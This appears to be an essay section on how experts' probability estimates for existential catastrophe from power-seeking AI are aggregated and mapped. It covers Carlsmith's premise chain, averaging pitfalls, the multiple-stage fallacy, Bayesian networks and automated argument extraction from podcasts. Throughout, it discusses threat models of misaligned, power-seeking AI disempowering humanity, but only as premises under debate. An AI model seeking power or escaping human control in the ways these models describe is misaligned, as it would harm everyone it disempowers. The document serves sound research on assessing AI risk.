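Twelve reviewers agreed to make their answers public. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. Readers can learn little from these figures alone about why the reviewers disagree.

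The map shows which premises experts disagree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the philosopher David Thorstad are at nearly opposite ends of the range. Multiplying each one's answers gives estimates that differ by a factor of about two million. They almost agree on when such systems will be possible and on whether losing power would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from premise 3, where they differ by a factor of 750, and premise 5, where they differ by a factor of 190. The other four premises together contribute a factor of only 14.

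Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and thought there were many ways for the world to miss or ignore warnings. Thorstad doubted that any loss of power would be permanent, and wanted a better argument that instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has since developed this objection at length, arguing that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. Instrumental convergence is part of the support for the third of the six premises, so a map showing only the premises would identify the relevant one but leave out this dispute.

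Large differences can also come from several mild disagreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but lower ones for the first (25%), fifth (20%) and sixth (50%). None of these looks extreme, but together they reduce his overall estimate to 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

The superforecasters accepted the first three premises more readily than Carlsmith did. The product of their medians for those premises is 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three premises, it is 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith. They apparently expected the technology to arrive and people to be tempted to use it, but doubted that people would let the damage grow out of control.

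Carlsmith did not move far towards them. He did not find the written arguments he had read very persuasive, and he was unsure how much to defer to numbers given without arguments on a long-run question. This is a reasonable way to put argument quality ahead of headcount, but it makes him the judge of replies to his own argument.

### Averaging the premises or the conclusions

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, yet their median overall estimate was 1%. Some of them may have given overall estimates that didn't match their own premise estimates. But the two figures could differ even if everyone multiplied correctly, because multiplying the group's medians can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product.

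Suppose an argument has two premises. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each expert puts the conclusion at 0.09, so the average of their conclusions is also 0.09. If we average the premises first, each premise gets 0.5, and the conclusion comes to 0.25. This is a numerical version of the discursive dilemma, in which a majority accepts every premise but rejects the conclusion.

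For two premises with probabilities p and q, the gap is the covariance between the experts' answers:

$$\overline{pq} = \bar p\,\bar q + \operatorname{Cov}(p,q).$$

The covariance here is −0.16 because people who doubt one premise accept the other. If the people who find one premise likely also tend to find the others likely, the covariance is positive, and averaging each premise before multiplying makes the estimate too low rather than too high.

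That seems to be the usual pattern for AI risk. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, even though both methods use the same numbers and give each reviewer equal weight.

Pooling by premise makes most sense when the experts are specialists, for example when one knows about machine learning and another about how governments respond to disasters. But then each specialist's answer should get more weight on their own subject, and a plain average weights everyone equally. If the experts instead hold competing views of the whole problem, the premise-by-premise average combines Thorstad's view of alignment with Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment, and may describe a position that nobody holds.

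Part of the trouble is that the later answers are conditional. An expert who gives the first premise 0.1 is describing an unlikely world when answering the second. If the group's view is the mean of its members' views, its probability for the second premise, given the first, is

$$q_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum p_i q_i}{\sum p_i},$$

which weights each person's answer by how likely they thought the first premise was. In the example this is 0.18, not 0.5. Multiplying by the average of 0.5 for the first premise gives 0.09, and the two orders agree. Anyone who averages conditional answers with equal weights has quietly dropped this correction.

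### The attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, made the most ambitious attempt to pool many people's judgements of the premises. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, had offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate of AI risk. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that artificial general intelligence would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

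Multiplying the pooled answers to the premises gave 18.7%. When the same people were asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, their pooled answer was 23.2%.

Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The method comes from a paper on why we see no aliens despite high estimates of how many there should be. A single low answer makes the whole product small, because multiplying by the other probabilities can't raise it. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of odds and got 1.6%.

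Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* objected to that last step. One pointed out that 7.6% of the results were above 35%. If that means we have a 7.6% chance of living in a world with more than 35% risk, such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the results was 9.65%.

Another reader showed why the choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters for decisions. Suppose you think your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You gain $80 if you win the bet and lose $20 if you don't. The mean chance is 25%, so you expect to gain $5. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, so you would refuse a bet that makes money on average.

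These replies seem right to me as arithmetic about bets, and the simulation itself couldn't have produced the drop.

Because the computer drew each answer independently, the mean of the results equals the product of the mean answers, apart from sampling noise. The 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The 18.7% is higher than 9.65% because Bates had also pooled each premise by the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%. Drawing each premise from a different person also removes the correlation between one person's answers, and among Carlsmith's reviewers this alone halved the mean.

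Bates replied that the average was never the main point. If houses in your area had a 10% yearly risk of fire, and a builder told you that the risk was 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest, you would want to find out who wired yours, and then either sell it or stop worrying. Bates would likewise put more money into learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

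This is good advice if the spread of answers reflects different ways the world could be, but a survey can't show that it does. As another reader noted, one can describe a 10% risk as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or as an even chance of 1% or 19%, and each description suggests a different strategy. The 42 answers differ because people disagree, and their disagreement may not correspond to anything an investigator could check, as one could check Smith's wiring.

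### Do long chains push estimates down?

Another objection, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, applies to Carlsmith's own numbers as much as to Bates's. If any event is divided into enough steps and each is given a moderate probability, the product will be small. People are often reluctant to give a premise a probability above 90%. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53% and twelve to 28%, even if the extra six only spell out what the first six already assumed.

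People may also estimate a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. If they are competent, there is a 20% chance of a large AI disaster and a 20% chance that nobody can correct it. If they are incompetent, both chances are 80%. Taken separately, each premise has a probability of 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But a disaster would be evidence of incompetence, so the chance that nobody can correct it should rise to 68%, which makes the correct probability of both 34%.

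A chain of premises can also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, since someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The reviewer Nate Soares thought the argument was the wrong way round, because survival is what requires many things to go right. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Lifland would ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and thinks that asking only how to avoid catastrophe biases estimates downwards.

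The problem of structure remains when the argument is reversed. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which humanity has several layers of protection. Grossi argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other.

In the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answers that some events really do require many steps, and that a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook many of them. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in two other ways, one with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, and one about humanity being fine. The results agree, but this is a weak test because Carlsmith had tried to make them agree.

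The other respondents provide better evidence. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Bates's respondents had a product of 18.7% and an overall estimate of 23.2%, and the superforecasters had 0.2% and 1%. The overall estimate was higher in all three cases, as the objection predicts, though pooling may explain part of the gap for the two groups. The effect looks modest among people who already take the risk seriously. It could be large for sceptics, because their estimates are so low that changing each premise by a few percentage points could change the product several-fold.

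AI Impacts avoided the problem in 2024 with *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which gives each argument's premises and counterarguments but no probabilities. Carlsmith's argument is only one of the ten. Others concern people gaining destructive tools, or competition that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. The list shows readers what a single chain of premises omits, but they can't add the arguments up into a total risk, because that would count some disasters more than once. The tenth argument relies on headcount, since it cites the many experts who think the risk is substantial.

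### From a chain to a network

The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) tried to map the whole debate about AI risk. Its researchers drew the main hypotheses as boxes and joined them with arrows. The map covered questions such as how machines might reach human-level ability, how fast progress would then be, and whether technical safety work would succeed. The researchers built it in software that could accept probabilities later.

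*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter from a later project to automate this work, describes how MTAIR included Carlsmith's argument. The argument's six premises supplied an "inside view", an estimate based on how the catastrophe would happen. Another part of the map held general priors, an "outside view" based on broader comparisons, and a third part set the weight of each view. If the inside view gives 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and a user gives the inside view three times as much weight, the combined estimate is 4%. The user has to choose the weights, since the premises on the map don't determine them.

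A map of this kind becomes a calculation once it is a Bayesian network. Each box is a variable, such as whether governments are competent, and each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. The arrows can't form a loop. Every box has a table with its probability for each combination of the boxes that point to it, known as its parents. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is then

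$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i).$$

In the example of competent and incompetent governments, arrows run from competence to the disaster and to the failure to correct it. The network needs five numbers, one for competence and two for each of the other boxes. It gives 34% without anyone having to imagine the earlier premise correctly. It also works backwards, so if a disaster happens, the probability that governments are incompetent rises from 50% to 80%, and everything that depends on competence changes too.

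This improves on a chain, but it requires many more probabilities. A yes-or-no box with three parents needs eight, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these from judgement, for combinations of events they have never considered. Some researchers therefore use a conditional tree, a smaller structure of a few forecasting questions chosen because their answers would change the estimate most. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, questions chosen this way were nine times as informative as standard ones from forecasting platforms.

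Maps are also slow to draw. Bates searched two online forums for models of AI risk with a probability on each step and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. AMTAIR, the later project, uses language models to turn written arguments into networks. It first extracts the claims and how they support each other, including assumptions the writer left unstated, and then adds the probabilities. This lets a person check the structure before numbers make it look precise.

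The chapter's own summary of Carlsmith shows why such checks are necessary. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six premises at 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives the total as about 5%. Those numbers multiply to 6.4%, and they don't match the ones in Carlsmith's report. The chapter also changes the deadline in the first premise, the development of transformative AI, from 2070 to "this century". Readers can easily check this summary against the original, but an automated system that processed hundreds of arguments could make many such errors without anyone noticing.

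### Extracting the arguments from 493 podcasts

The largest automated map so far leaves out the probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and extracted the reasoning. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and made the final decision at each step. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

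The method sorts premises into five types. The examples below come from guests who disagree about existential risk. The last two columns show how common each type is in their arguments and how often it is the root of a disagreement. A root disagreement is one that doesn't depend on any of the others.

| Type | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 39% | 19% |
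| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 11% | 26% |
| Cause | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AIs | 29% | 40% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | Permanent control of superintelligence is a "perpetual safety machine" | About 5% | About 4% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk are over causes and forecasts. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also found that its two camps differed mainly over how the world works. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed over what counts as a genuine relationship, but the sample of those arguments was too small to rule out chance.

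Yann LeCun puts the risk from AI at less than 1% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99%. Mapping their arguments is much more useful than comparing these numbers, because it shows where they disagree. Koçak and colleagues found seven points on which the two contradict each other, four of which depend on a single forecast of whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The other roots of their disagreement are whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

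76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests usually stated their facts and forecasts, but left out about four in ten of their values and definitions. The language models filled these gaps on the assumption that each speaker had a coherent argument in mind. This charitable assumption is often right, but it also credits speakers who skipped a step with a premise that makes their argument work. The method may therefore hide flaws that a judge of argument quality would want to find.

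The models grouped arguments from different speakers that relied on the same causal mechanism, keeping optimists and pessimists separate. The researchers then matched the two sides by hand under shared questions. On existential risk, the leading pessimistic mechanism was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, with 14 arguments from 12 speakers. The leading optimistic one was the lack of a credible near-term path to superintelligence, with 10 arguments from 10 speakers. These totals only count arguments, so a mechanism can lead the list because it is sound, because it is famous, or because Fridman invited many people who believe it.

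Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They first extracted the arguments from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same ones. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, after revisions to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from summaries that language models had written, so they couldn't catch a misreading of the original interview. They also checked only the extraction, while the findings about causes and forecasts depend on a later stage, in which the models compared thousands of pairs.

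Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether any premise is true or any argument sound. They only map the claims, including LeCun's about AI assistants and Yampolskiy's about self-modifying software. A reader learns from the map that the dispute depends on whether good systems could contain bad ones, but must look elsewhere for evidence on whether they could.

### Does mapping improve a group's reasoning?

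The best-known experiments on this question tested BARD, a system that researchers at Monash University in Australia developed for US intelligence analysts. It combines Bayesian networks with the Delphi method. Each member of a small group builds a network for a problem, sees the others' work and revises their own. The group then agrees on a final version with a written report.

In the main trial, reported in 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with ordinary office software. Everyone got the same three problems, which required weighing several pieces of uncertain evidence. The teams did much better on all three, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. The trial can't show how much the maps helped, because the BARD users also had teammates and training. In an earlier experiment on individuals, which is better evidence about mapping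 itself, people who built networks outscored those who didn't by about 0.8 standard deviations.

Practice at mapping may also help people reason without a map. In a 2018 Princeton study co-written by Adam Elga, students in a seminar on diagramming philosophical arguments improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from a law school entrance test. The students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, so some of the difference may come from who signed up.

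The BARD problems had correct answers that followed from the information provided. A network helps with such problems because people who reason in their heads count the same evidence twice or forget how common something was. Arguments about AI risk contain such mistakes too, including treating premises as independent when several share a cause. But Kokotajlo and Thorstad could both have used a perfect network and still entered 75% and 0.1% for the same premise. A fairer trial for AI risk would compare teams that draw a map with teams that only talk. The teams would have to argue about a question whose answer the organisers already know, such as the result of an unpublished experiment on controlling AI agents.
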